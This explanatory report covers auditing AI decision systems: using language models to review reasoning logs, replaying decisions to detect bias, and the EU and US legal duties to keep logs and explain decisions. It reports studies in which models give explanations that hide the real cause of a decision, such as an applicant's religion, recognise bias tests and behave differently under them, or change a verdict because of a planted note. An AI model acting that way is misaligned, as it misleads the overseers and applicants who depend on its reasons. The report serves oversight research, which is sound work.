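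Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a fairly direct test with ten models. They asked each model to answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation, without hinting that it was wrong. They then showed the same model its output and asked whether it had a correct answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning. Other versions of the test used different combinations. The paper reports agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Converted back to percentages, the averages are:

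| What the model had to write | How often it recognised this afterwards |
|---|---|
| Right answer, right reasoning | 83% |
| Right answer, wrong reasoning | 79% |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasoning | 90% |
| Right answer, incomplete reasoning | 46% |

Wrong reasoning was harder for the models to recognise behind a right answer than behind a wrong one, as it was for people. GPT-4o recognised all of its right answers that were reached through wrong reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised about 62% and GPT-5 about 48%, which is no better than chance.

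Some of these failures may have come from writing the explanations rather than reviewing them. If a model was supposed to give a wrong explanation but gave a sound one, it would be correct to deny that the explanation was wrong. The test was also easier than searching real logs, because the question named the flaw and the expected reply was always "yes". A model that tends to agree would score well without reading closely.

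The models were worst at detecting incomplete reasoning, and Park and colleagues' participants also found omissions hardest to spot. Step 3 of the loan rubric is meant to address this by requiring the reviewer to cite the line for each required fact. An omission then shows up as a missing citation, whereas a reviewer asked only whether the reasoning is complete can easily answer yes.

Self-consistency is a poor basis for choosing a reviewer. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more self-consistent models also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes. This pattern appeared between models, but a single model's consistency on a topic did not predict where it would make mistakes.

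Other information can sway a reviewer too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave a reviewer tools to check an agent's work. The agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database, and the reviewer confirmed that all 200 had arrived. But it had also received a false note from a supposed expert who had screened the work, and it marked the run as failed. Its score was 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the note. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that models' verdicts changed with details such as who had supposedly written a response and when, and that their explanations often omitted this. A reviewer's explanation of its label is therefore no more reliable than the reasoning traces it reviews, so people checking a flag should read the cited line.

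A bank can remove some of these influences before the reviewer sees the log. Ordinary software can perform step 1 of the rubric by comparing each decision with the reference, then delete the output and any earlier flags from the log. The bank should send the reviewer a mixture of right and wrong decisions and sort the labels afterwards, because a rubric that described every decision as right would disclose what the deletions were meant to hide.

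Hiding too much from reviewers causes other errors. CAISI's reviewers struggled to tell from the log whether a run had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the outcome. They also became much more reliable when they had the intended solution, because they stopped flagging legitimate but unusual methods. For loans, the intended solution is mainly the list of required facts, which the bank can supply without revealing the decision.

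### The cost, and who checks the checker

Kirgis and colleagues discuss practical objections to using language models to review logs. If nobody can trust an agent without reading its logs, and a language model reads them, then somebody has to check that model, then check that check, and so on. Reading long logs with the best models is also expensive, and the money might be better spent on more tests.

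Automated reading costs little. Kapoor and colleagues' runs cost about $40,000 and involved 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. At the price they list for GPT-5, $1.25 per million input tokens, reading them all once would have cost about $3,100, plus the cost of the reviewer's output. Several rounds of rubric-writing would multiply that, but most rounds need only a sample. People's time is the larger expense, because with one correct flag in 38, someone would have to read about 38 flagged logs to confirm each flaw.

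Kirgis and colleagues reply to the regress by arguing that reviewing is easier than acting. An agent has to behave coherently over thousands of steps, whereas a reviewer looks for one behaviour in a finished text, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reviewer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), by contrast, argues that judging a chain of reasoning usually takes more ability than judging the answer, because the reviewer has to verify every step. It calls flawed reasoning with a correct answer the most critical case.

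Which of them is right depends on the flaw. A reviewer doesn't need to be good at lending to notice that the agent copied a figure from March, and CAISI's reviewers could recognise a downloaded solution without being able to solve the challenge. But in a long mathematical argument, a reviewer that could not have found the proof may also miss a gap in it. Automated review is therefore most dependable for shortcuts that leave a visible action in the log.

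Some checks, such as whether two dates of birth match, do not rely on anyone's judgment, so the chain of reviewers checking reviewers can end sooner than the objection suggests. A bank can also test a reviewer by taking 100 sound logs, replacing the credit file in each with a stranger's, mixing them with ordinary logs and counting how many of the altered logs the reviewer flags. If it flags 80, the bank can estimate that it catches roughly 80% of errors of that kind. Planted errors only cover faults that somebody has already thought of, so people still have to read a random sample of unflagged logs.

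## Testing logged decisions by re-running and comparing them

A log records what a system received and what it did, but not what it would have done with a different input. Without knowing that, a reviewer cannot be sure that a particular fact caused the decision, even if the reasoning trace cites it.

In one example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer and received two copies of an application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one copy with the explanation that the debts were too high for the income, and approved the other with the explanation that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion, so a reviewer with either log would have found an ordinary financial argument. One such pair could be chance, but across 2,500 applications the model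 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed mentioned religion.

The researchers found this preference through an *intervention*, changing one thing and keeping everything else the same. The hint test for reasoning traces works the same way.

### Replaying a logged decision

A *replay* runs a logged decision again, unchanged or with one input altered, to see whether the outcome changes. A bank could replay its loan agent's decisions as follows:

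1. Choose a sample of logged decisions and restore the system version, instructions and documents that the log identifies.
2. Give the agent the tool results stored in the log, so that a new entry at the credit bureau cannot affect the result.
3. Run each case unaltered, to see how often the outcome changes by itself.
4. Change one input and run each case again.
5. Compare the two sets of outcomes.

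If the changed input is irrelevant to the decision, the outcome should stay the same. The bank can also change an input that should matter. The agent approved David Moreau, for example, using an old figure for his debts. If the bank lowers the income on his application from €3,100 to €1,900, his debt payments rise to 44.5% of income and the policy requires refusal. If the agent still approves him, it is not using the income on the application.

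In Anna Keller's case, the bank would replace the stranger's credit file with her own, which shows no default. The agent should still refuse her, because her debts are too high. If it approves her, the original refusal depended on the stranger's default. If it does the calculation and refuses her, the wrong file probably made no difference.

### The postcode example

Suppose the bank suspects that its agent favours applicants from wealthy postcodes, although the lending policy does not mention postcodes. It takes 1,000 logged approvals from those postcodes, all of them correct under the policy. When it re-runs them unaltered, 20 become refusals by chance. When it re-runs them with only the postcode changed, to one in a poorer area, 60 become refusals.

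The refusal rate rose from 2% to 6%, so the change of postcode accounts for a net 40 refusals, or 4 percentage points, rather than all 60. The figure is net because the new postcode may have caused more than 40 refusals and prevented a few others.

If the two sets of runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.3 to 5.7 points. It would be narrower if many of the same applications changed both times. The bank can also use McNemar's test, which counts only the applications whose results differ between the two re-runs:

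χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here *b* is the number of applications refused only with the new postcode and *c* is the number refused only with the old one. If no application was refused both times, *b* is 60 and *c* is 20, so χ² is 39² / 80, or 19.0. If the postcode had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time.

All 1,000 approvals were right, so every refusal in the re-runs is a mistake. When the new postcode causes the refusal, the original approval was right but depended on the postcode, which should not have counted.

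The bank cannot yet tell which approvals depended on the postcode, because about 20 of the 60 that changed might have changed anyway. It could run each of the 60 another 20 times with each postcode. If the agent approves an application all 20 times with the old postcode but only six times with the new one, the approval clearly depends on the postcode. Some approvals that never changed may also be unsound, because the postcode may have counted in the applicant's favour without deciding the outcome.

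### How often systems disagree with themselves

Many audits omit the unaltered re-run, which shows how often decisions change when the input stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no actions. The runs disagreed in 8.7% of comparisons overall. The rate was lowest for sending a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for advising caution with a controlled drug (17.9%), for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the disagreement rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

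Making the models always pick the most likely word eliminated disagreement between runs in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. Runs of a model they accessed over the internet still disagreed in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the original agent's disagreement. But a bank that runs its agent once per application should test single runs rather than majority votes.

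Subtracting 2% from 6% works in the postcode example because every case began as an approval and could change in only one direction. Subtraction can fail when a sample mixes approvals and refusals. Suppose the agent approves a borderline applicant 50% of the time with one postcode and 60% with another. Two runs with the first postcode disagree half the time, and so do one run with each postcode (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5). Subtracting the noise from the rate of changed decisions therefore gives zero, although the postcode shifts the chance of approval by 10 percentage points.

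The postcode's effect shows in the direction in which decisions change. Among 1,000 such applicants, the agent would approve about 300 only with the second postcode and about 200 only with the first. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend a test that takes direction into account, such as McNemar's.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) swapped the patient's gender in emergency cases and counted how often a model assigned a different level of urgency. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, report that the rates for the five models it tested ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%. Those changes could be mostly noise, so the more informative measure in *EQUITRIAGE* is the ratio of changes that gave the woman too low a priority to changes that gave the man too low a priority.

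### What published replays have found

Most published replays change an invented person's name or description, though they usually start from test cases rather than a deployer's log. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical except for a typically Black or White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the White candidate for a phone screen in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. It therefore chose just one of the two candidates in 5.8% of pairs, but the net gap in favour of White names was 2.1 percentage points. Nine of the newer models favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap.

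In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) changed the names in job applications, credit files and emergency cases and sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. After correction for multiple testing, none of their 36 planned comparisons showed an effect. Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, which was at least as large as any effect of the names.

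The models also recognised obvious tests. When four candidates differed only in their names, the models ranked them equal every time, and when asked the purpose of the request, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties do not prove that the models had a hidden preference. Because such ties make the comparison uninformative, a bank would do better to submit each altered application separately in its usual format.

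Medical results are mixed. Young and Matthews varied race and sex in pain cases for 24 configurations of 17 models, and none of 1,386 comparisons showed a difference after correction. The evidence was weaker for opioid decisions, where a smaller study in the same paper could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Configuration mattered much more, since the same reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

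By contrast, Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test in which recommendations did change with the patient's background. The test ran nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different backgrounds. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for patients labelled LGBTQIA+ as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for patients with high incomes.

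To look beyond the usual categories, Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 inputs from each task and propose details that might influence decisions. Software then wrote versions of the inputs with and without each detail. In the loan task, five of seven models favoured women by roughly 2 to 3 points without citing gender as a reason. Two small models approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often than informal ones, which a bank that tested only names would have missed.

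### Comparing matched cases

If the bank cannot re-run its agent, it can test the effect of postcode using applications already in its log. It lists every field the policy makes relevant, finds pairs of applications that match on all of those fields but come from different kinds of postcode, and compares the decisions.

Suppose there are 400 pairs in which both applicants have the same debt payments as a share of income, below 40%, and neither has defaulted. The agent approved only the applicant from the wealthy postcode in 30 pairs, and only the other applicant in 12. The net difference is 18 pairs, or 4.5 percentage points, and McNemar's test with its continuity correction gives 17² / 42, or 6.9. The policy required approval for all 800 applicants, so the difference suggests that some of the correct approvals in wealthy postcodes depended on the postcode.

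Comparing logged decisions about two different people gives weaker evidence than replaying one decision, because the people may differ in some way that the log omits. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) examined nearly 9 million US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied Black applicants about 9 percentage points more often than White applicants. The gap fell to 2 points when the researchers compared applicants with similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans, at the same lender and in the same county and month.

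They then checked the recommendations of the automated underwriting systems that most lenders use. These systems do not receive the applicant's race, yet they recommended denial 1.5 points more often for Black applicants than for White applicants who looked the same in the data. The systems must have used something the researchers could not see, such as cash reserves. The researchers had already accounted for these recommendations when they found the 2-point gap, so the 1.5 points cannot be subtracted from it. But lenders with stricter standards had larger gaps, and the least strict had almost none, which also suggests that missing facts about risk explain part of the 2 points.

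Matching on every field can also hide a fault. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied 79,251 loans from an online lender whose model does not receive race or gender. Such a model treats applicants with identical inputs identically, so a perfect matched comparison would find no difference. The researchers instead compared profits by group. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that the lender charged women too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers earned less than loans to other groups, so the error there seems to have favoured the borrowers. A matched comparison would miss both errors because they came from how the model weighed the inputs it was allowed to use.

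Matching can also help with a single complaint. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) describes a method that finds the applicants most similar to the person complaining, divides them by group and compares how many in each group succeeded. Close matches become scarce when many fields are relevant. Ten fields with five possible values each allow almost 10 million combinations, which is far more than the number of applications most lenders have.

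### Testing where the shortcut fails

The bank can also test its agent where the suspected cue is misleading, such as in a town where people in expensive postcodes often have large debts.

A fall in overall accuracy would not show that the postcode was the cause, because the town's applications might also be harder or come with unfamiliar documents. The bank should split the new cases into those where the postcode points to the correct decision and those where it doesn't. If the agent gets 97 of 100 right in the first group and 80 of 100 in the second, the postcode is a much more likely explanation.

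The best-known example of this method is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee wrote in 2020 and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021. They followed the approach of earlier papers to train models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Images of patients with the disease came from scientific publications and websites, while those of patients without it came from one US hospital, so anything that distinguished the two sources also predicted the disease.

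The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. The researchers checked whether the models' complexity or the labeling of the Spanish X-rays explained the drop. Simpler models lost as much, and the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

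The researchers then altered the images to test particular cues. X-rays carry a marker showing which side of the body is which, and its style differed between the sources. When the researchers put a marker typical of the COVID-19 images on another X-ray, the models' estimated odds of disease rose. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. The tests at new hospitals had shown that something was wrong, and altering the images revealed one of the causes.

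A system that relies on a shortcut can still pass a test in a new setting if the same cue predicts the answer there. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning also correlated with COVID-19 in the Spanish images, so some of the performance that carried over to those images may have come from a shortcut.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before testing a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked whether image sharpness or contrast could separate positive from negative X-rays. Both could in one popular public dataset, but neither could in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Such a check shows which shortcuts are available, but not whether a model uses them.

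Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* that language models assessing emergency patients were more robust to new settings and missing data than conventional machine learning.

### What these tests can miss

Re-running a decision on a different version of a model does not explain the original decision. Of three OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, the first had a gap of 2.1 points in favour of White names, the next had a gap of 0.6 points in favour of Black names, and the third had no clear gap. A bank therefore cannot use a new model to find out why a retired one approved somebody, but it could re-run a sample of decisions every month while the old model is still running.

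An agent may also respond to an altered input by calling a tool it did not use the first time, and the log will contain no result for that call. Bellibatlu and colleagues avoided this by preparing a fixed result for every medical test their agent could order. To do the same, the bank would need a simulated credit bureau.

Altered cases can be unrealistic. If the bank changes Moreau's postcode but not his street, the address no longer exists, and an agent that refuses him may be reacting sensibly to a sign of fraud. In the religion example from Arcuschin and colleagues, the software described an applicant called Miguel Garcia as Hindu, which is possible but unusual. Their quality check rejected 42% of the proposed details because the edits also changed something else.

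The bank can check for this problem by replacing each postcode with one from another wealthy area, which also won't match the street. If nearly 60 approvals again become refusals, the mismatch is probably the cause, rather than the area. The random patches in the X-ray study served the same purpose.

Other inputs may carry the same information as the one the bank changes. An applicant's employer and bank branch can reveal where they live, so the agent might still favour a wealthy area after the postcode is removed, and the test would underestimate the effect of location. But if the bank changed everything associated with a wealthy area, it would also change income, which should affect the decision. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) illustrates this problem with a woman applying for a loan. Its male version of her has a higher income and a larger bank balance, because the method assumes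 that gender influenced both. That may be a fair way to study discrimination, but the result depends on the assumption and does not show whether the lender's system responded to gender itself.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different signals of the same group, such as dialect and explicit labels, changed models' behaviour in different ways. A test that varies only names therefore does not rule out an effect of dialect.

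Finally, re-running a decision can only reveal a shortcut that somebody has thought to test. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues found 34 of 40 preferences that they had secretly planted in a model's instructions, but it has the same limit. Flags from users can suggest what to test next. Keller's complaint, for example, would lead the bank to try credit files with the wrong date of birth, which a search for social bias would probably never include.

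### What an outside auditor can do

| Test | From logs alone | With access to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Matched cases | Yes, if the log has every relevant field | Not required, but a replay can check the result |
| New setting | Only if the system has already worked there and the right decisions are known | The auditor can submit new cases |
| Altered replay | No | Yes, with the same version, instructions and tools |

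If the bank uses a commercial language model, an auditor can pay for access to the same model and send it the logged application. But this tests the bank's agent only if the log also contains the full instructions and tool results, and the provider still offers the same version of the model.

Auditors who cannot access a system can sometimes use very detailed records instead. The lender that Coots and colleagues studied withheld its risk score but supplied all the inputs to it. The researchers trained their own model on those inputs, and it overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. To check whether the lender's model was likely to have the same fault, they compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate and found that women defaulted less often than men. These results are good evidence of a pattern, but they cannot establish why the lender set a particular borrower's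 rate.

If a bank will not give an auditor direct access, it could run the replays itself on cases the auditor chooses. The auditor should mix altered and unaltered applications without saying which are which, then compare the results for the unaltered ones with the log. If the agent normally repeats 98% of its approvals but only 80% match in the bank's re-runs, the bank is probably not running the system that made the original decisions.

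## What the law requires, and how it treats right results with wrong reasons

An auditor usually needs a bank's cooperation to re-run its decisions. Applicants and public authorities have some legal rights of their own, which rest on three duties: to keep logs, to explain a decision to the person it affects, and to review it if that person objects. These duties can fall on different organisations and begin on different dates. The duties to explain and review often arise only after an unfavourable decision.

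### Keeping logs

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness, filter job applications or decide who qualifies for public benefits. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it in use.

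Article 12 lists specific log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Because the article has no such list for a loan agent, the provider could argue that recording each recommendation and any software errors is enough. An authority could reply that nobody can monitor a lending system without knowing which credit file it read. The technical standards now being prepared may settle this question.

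Two other articles set how long logs must be kept. *Article 19*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6), also reproduced there, puts the same duty on deployers. Financial institutions instead keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires, so the six-month minimum matters more to employers and public bodies. An employer whose system rejected someone in January might delete the log in July, before the applicant hears of anyone else with the same complaint.

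The words "under their control" also limit the duty. If a bank rents a language model and receives only a summary of its reasoning, the bank has no raw trace to keep. Punzi and colleagues warn that when information is missing at the model's supplier, everyone further down the chain lacks it too. For example, a company that builds a hiring system on the model cannot document the system fully, the employer struggles to oversee it, and the applicant bears the consequences.

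The AI Act does not give applicants a right to read the log. Authorities can ask a provider for it. Since July 2026, the Act has let bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documentation through the regulator that supervises AI systems. An equality body could use this documentation to compare approvals with refusals, which no single applicant can do.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

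The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

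If a system is on the market before the Act's high-risk rules start to apply to it, the rules cover it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If one unit was lawfully on the market before the rules applied, later copies of the same type and model are exempt too. A bank that put its loan agent into service in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without these duties. It is not obvious whether replacing a retired language model with its successor would count as a significant change, and providers retire models often enough for this to matter.

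### Explaining a decision

The duty to explain is in a different part of the AI Act. *Article 86* lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of an Annex III system (other than one for critical infrastructure) and must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

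The EU did not postpone Article 86, but the right to an explanation that it grants has no practical effect yet. The European Commission gave the reason in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), while the delay was still a proposal. No system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody owes an explanation before then. The final regulation postponed those rules, so the right becomes usable on 2 December 2027.

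The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. They can do this for some faults but not others. Anna Keller could challenge a false reason, such as the recent default. But in the variation where the agent followed a sales assistant's comment, the bank could cite her high debt payments, which are arguably the main element of the decision, and she would have nothing to challenge.

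The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has contained a stronger right since May 2018. Someone subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to the customer's data. Handing over a formula would not be enough, but saying how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

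An organisation cannot meet that test with a plausible reason composed afterwards, and the hint tests suggest that a language model's reasoning trace is sometimes such a reason. Replaying Keller's application with her own credit file, and telling her the result, would come closer to what the court described.

The Dutch data protection authority suggests in its consultation draft of April 2026 that an organisation using an opaque language model may find it practically impossible to make automated decisions lawfully, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The commentary calls this one of the strictest positions so far, but argues that the laws generally do not require source code or a reconstruction of every computational step, and that a business can still describe the data, policies, model version, testing and human review behind a decision.

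Such a description would have exposed the error in Keller's original case if it identified the credit file. It would help less in the variation, because a list of the data would include the comment box but not show that the comment determined the decision. The Dutch concern is hard to dismiss on that point, although a lender can reduce it by replaying decisions or leaving the final calculation to ordinary software.

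American lenders have had a related duty since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give specific reasons for a refusal, and its official commentary says those reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered. A letter to Keller citing a recent default would meet this requirement, because the agent did consider the default, even though it belonged to someone else. But if the agent had followed the comment, a letter citing her debts would break the rule, even though her debts were too high. A useful explanation has to be accurate about both the agent's reasoning and the applicant.

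### Reviewing a decision

When the GDPR permits a solely automated decision under a contract or with consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. The refusal of Keller's loan may still count as solely automated, even though a loan officer confirmed it, because the officer took only nine seconds. According to the Mondaq commentary, European guidance and some court decisions require meaningful human involvement, so approval without real review is not enough. The Court of Justice has held that an automatically generated credit score can itself be a decision.

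California's rules under its consumer privacy law define human involvement more explicitly. A reviewer must understand the system's output, evaluate it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in areas such as employment, housing and healthcare. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that businesses already using this technology must comply from 1 January 2027. The state's risk assessment requirements already apply. Consumers can ask how the technology was used on them and can often opt out of it. A business doesn't have to offer some of the opt-outs if it lets consumers appeal to a qualified human reviewer.

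Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, goes further in one respect, because it covers technology that materially influences an important decision even if a human reviews every case properly. From 1 January 2027, a deployer must describe the technology's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The person can then ask to see and correct certain personal data and request a meaningful human review, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years.

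The state cannot fully enforce this yet. The US Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's earlier AI law, and on 27 April 2026 the court approved an agreed order that also covers the law replacing it. The company suing the state has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction. The attorney general may not even investigate violations that occur before the court rules on that request or within 14 days after the ruling. Legal 500 reported that the rules were still unfinished as of 10 November. The statute remains valid, so businesses still have to comply from January.

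In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill describes a comment on the draft rules, filed with the state in October 2026, that deals directly with the quality of reasons. An applicant told only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but one told that the system counted four months of experience against a minimum of twelve can question the record, the rule or the inference. Thornhill also proposes that organisations record, during each review, what the human reviewer actually considered, which would reveal when someone had confirmed a decision in nine seconds. Colorado has not adopted these proposals.

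The main duties compare as follows:

| Duty | Source | Who owes it | To whom | Period | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers | Authorities | At least six months | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Keep records | Colorado | Developers and deployers | The state | At least three years | 1 January 2027 |
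| Explain | GDPR, Article 15 | Whoever controls the personal data | The person, on request | Normally within a month | May 2018 |
| Explain | AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers | A person who considers the effect harmful, on request | None given | In practice, 2 December 2027 |
| Explain | Colorado | Deployers | A person with an adverse outcome | Within 30 days | 1 January 2027 |
| Explain | California | Businesses using the technology | The person, on request | Normally 45 days | 1 January 2027 |
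| Review | GDPR, Article 22 | Whoever controls the personal data | The person, on request | Normally within a month | May 2018 |
| Review | Colorado | Deployers | A person with an adverse outcome | As far as commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027 |

### The adverse-outcome gap

David Moreau got his loan because the agent copied an old debt figure instead of calculating a new one. He could afford the loan, so the approval was right. Under a law like Colorado's he would receive no notice, because nothing adverse happened. Article 86 would help him only if he considered the approval harmful. The access rights in the GDPR and California law apply even without a bad result, but someone has to request the information, and Moreau has no reason to.

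Keller, who was refused, has more rights, but they may not help her much, because a reviewer who recalculates her debts will uphold the refusal. A duty to reconsider the outcome does not by itself require the bank to record that the original reason was false, or to look for other applicants whose files the agent confused.

Keller could also ask the bank to remove the stranger's default from her record, even though she would still not get the loan. The GDPR gives people a right to correct their personal data whatever the outcome, while Colorado's law gives them that right after an adverse outcome. But correcting one record does not fix the faulty search.

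There is a reasonable case for giving notices only after bad results. A lender that had to send detailed reasons to every successful applicant would spend a lot on letters few would read, and a regulator with limited staff should attend first to people who have lost something. But the next applicant bears the risk of a bad method. Requiring deployers to check a random sample of approvals and refusals would address that risk at much lower cost than sending notices to everyone.

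The AI Act comes closest to addressing right results with wrong reasons through its monitoring rules. Logs cover favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones, and providers of high-risk systems must have a plan for monitoring them after sale. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, and could recommend checking the reasoning behind a sample of correct decisions. Without such a recommendation, a provider might monitor only errors and complaints and miss cases like Moreau's, which produce neither.

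### When a court finds a bad reason

Courts faced this problem long before AI. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court reviewed a decision by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. A utility company's managers had bought its preferred stock while the company was reorganising. The commission refused to let them exchange that stock for shares in the new company on the same terms as other holders, because it believed earlier court decisions prohibited managers from making such purchases.

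The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal. The commission might have had other good grounds, but the court would not supply them. It held that courts may judge an agency's decision only by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and sent the case back. The commission reached the same result again, this time relying on its own experience and the purposes of the statute, and the Supreme Court upheld that second decision in 1947.

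The four years of litigation made the commission find a reason it was prepared to defend and apply to others, though a critic could say they changed nothing for the managers. If a court could always substitute a better reason, an agency would have little incentive to get its reasons right as long as its results were defensible.

Harmless-error rules, by contrast, allow a court to uphold a right result reached through a flawed process. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main US statute on agency decisions, requires courts to take account of whether an error caused any prejudice. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a dispute over veterans' benefits, the Supreme Court held that the person challenging a decision normally has to show that the error did harm. Under these rules, nobody has to repeat a procedure whose result is certain.

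### One benefits decision under both rules

Suppose a US federal agency pays a heating allowance to people who live in an eligible county and have no more than $5,000 in savings. Ruth Allen applies. The agency's AI system takes her address from a former employer's letterhead, and the agency refuses her on the ground that she lives outside the eligible counties. She does live in one, but her bank statement, which she does not dispute, shows savings of $9,000, so the refusal is still correct.

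On a strict reading of *Chenery*, a court would consider only the address as the reason for the refusal, find that reason false, and send the case back. The agency would then refuse her again because of her savings. Under a harmless-error rule, the court would uphold the refusal because the savings limit requires it.

The two approaches would probably have the same outcome in this case, because courts do not usually send a decision back to the agency when the law would require the same result. The Supreme Court acknowledged that exception in *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023) but stressed that it is narrow. Allen would get no money, and the agency might have no legal order to fix how its system reads addresses.

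The approaches lead to different results when the agency has a judgment to make. Suppose the agency may disregard savings that an applicant needs for medical costs, and Allen's file contains a surgeon's estimate of $6,000. The agency never considered the estimate because it ended its review at the address. A court could not know whether the agency would have made the exception, so under *Chenery* the case should go back to the agency. A judge who looked only at the $9,000 and called the error harmless would be making the agency's decision.

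Now suppose the system rejects Allen because of the address, but the software that drafts the letters finds the $9,000 and cites that instead. *Chenery* would not help her, because the stated reason is sound. US courts seldom question whether an agency's stated reasons are its real ones, though they can if there is strong evidence that they are not. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. Allen's decision log might show a similar mismatch, but it is unclear whether a court would treat a convenient reason selected by software the same way as one invented by officials.

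A log would also affect whether Allen could show harm. To argue that the address mattered, she would need to know what the agency would have decided with the correct one, and she cannot find that out from a refusal letter. The agency could find out by replaying her application. If the system had misread the address of a neighbour who was entitled to the allowance, but approved her anyway, the neighbour would have no reason to sue, so neither rule would ever be applied.

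### Deference to audited systems

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US courts consider how agencies test AI systems. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, of which 445 were "high-impact". Courts have traditionally checked that expert agencies kept a record and gave reasons, since judges could seldom assess the technical substance. Caputo argues that these procedures have accumulated into a burden. One revision of an air pollution standard took three years and a 200-page explanation to change a single number.

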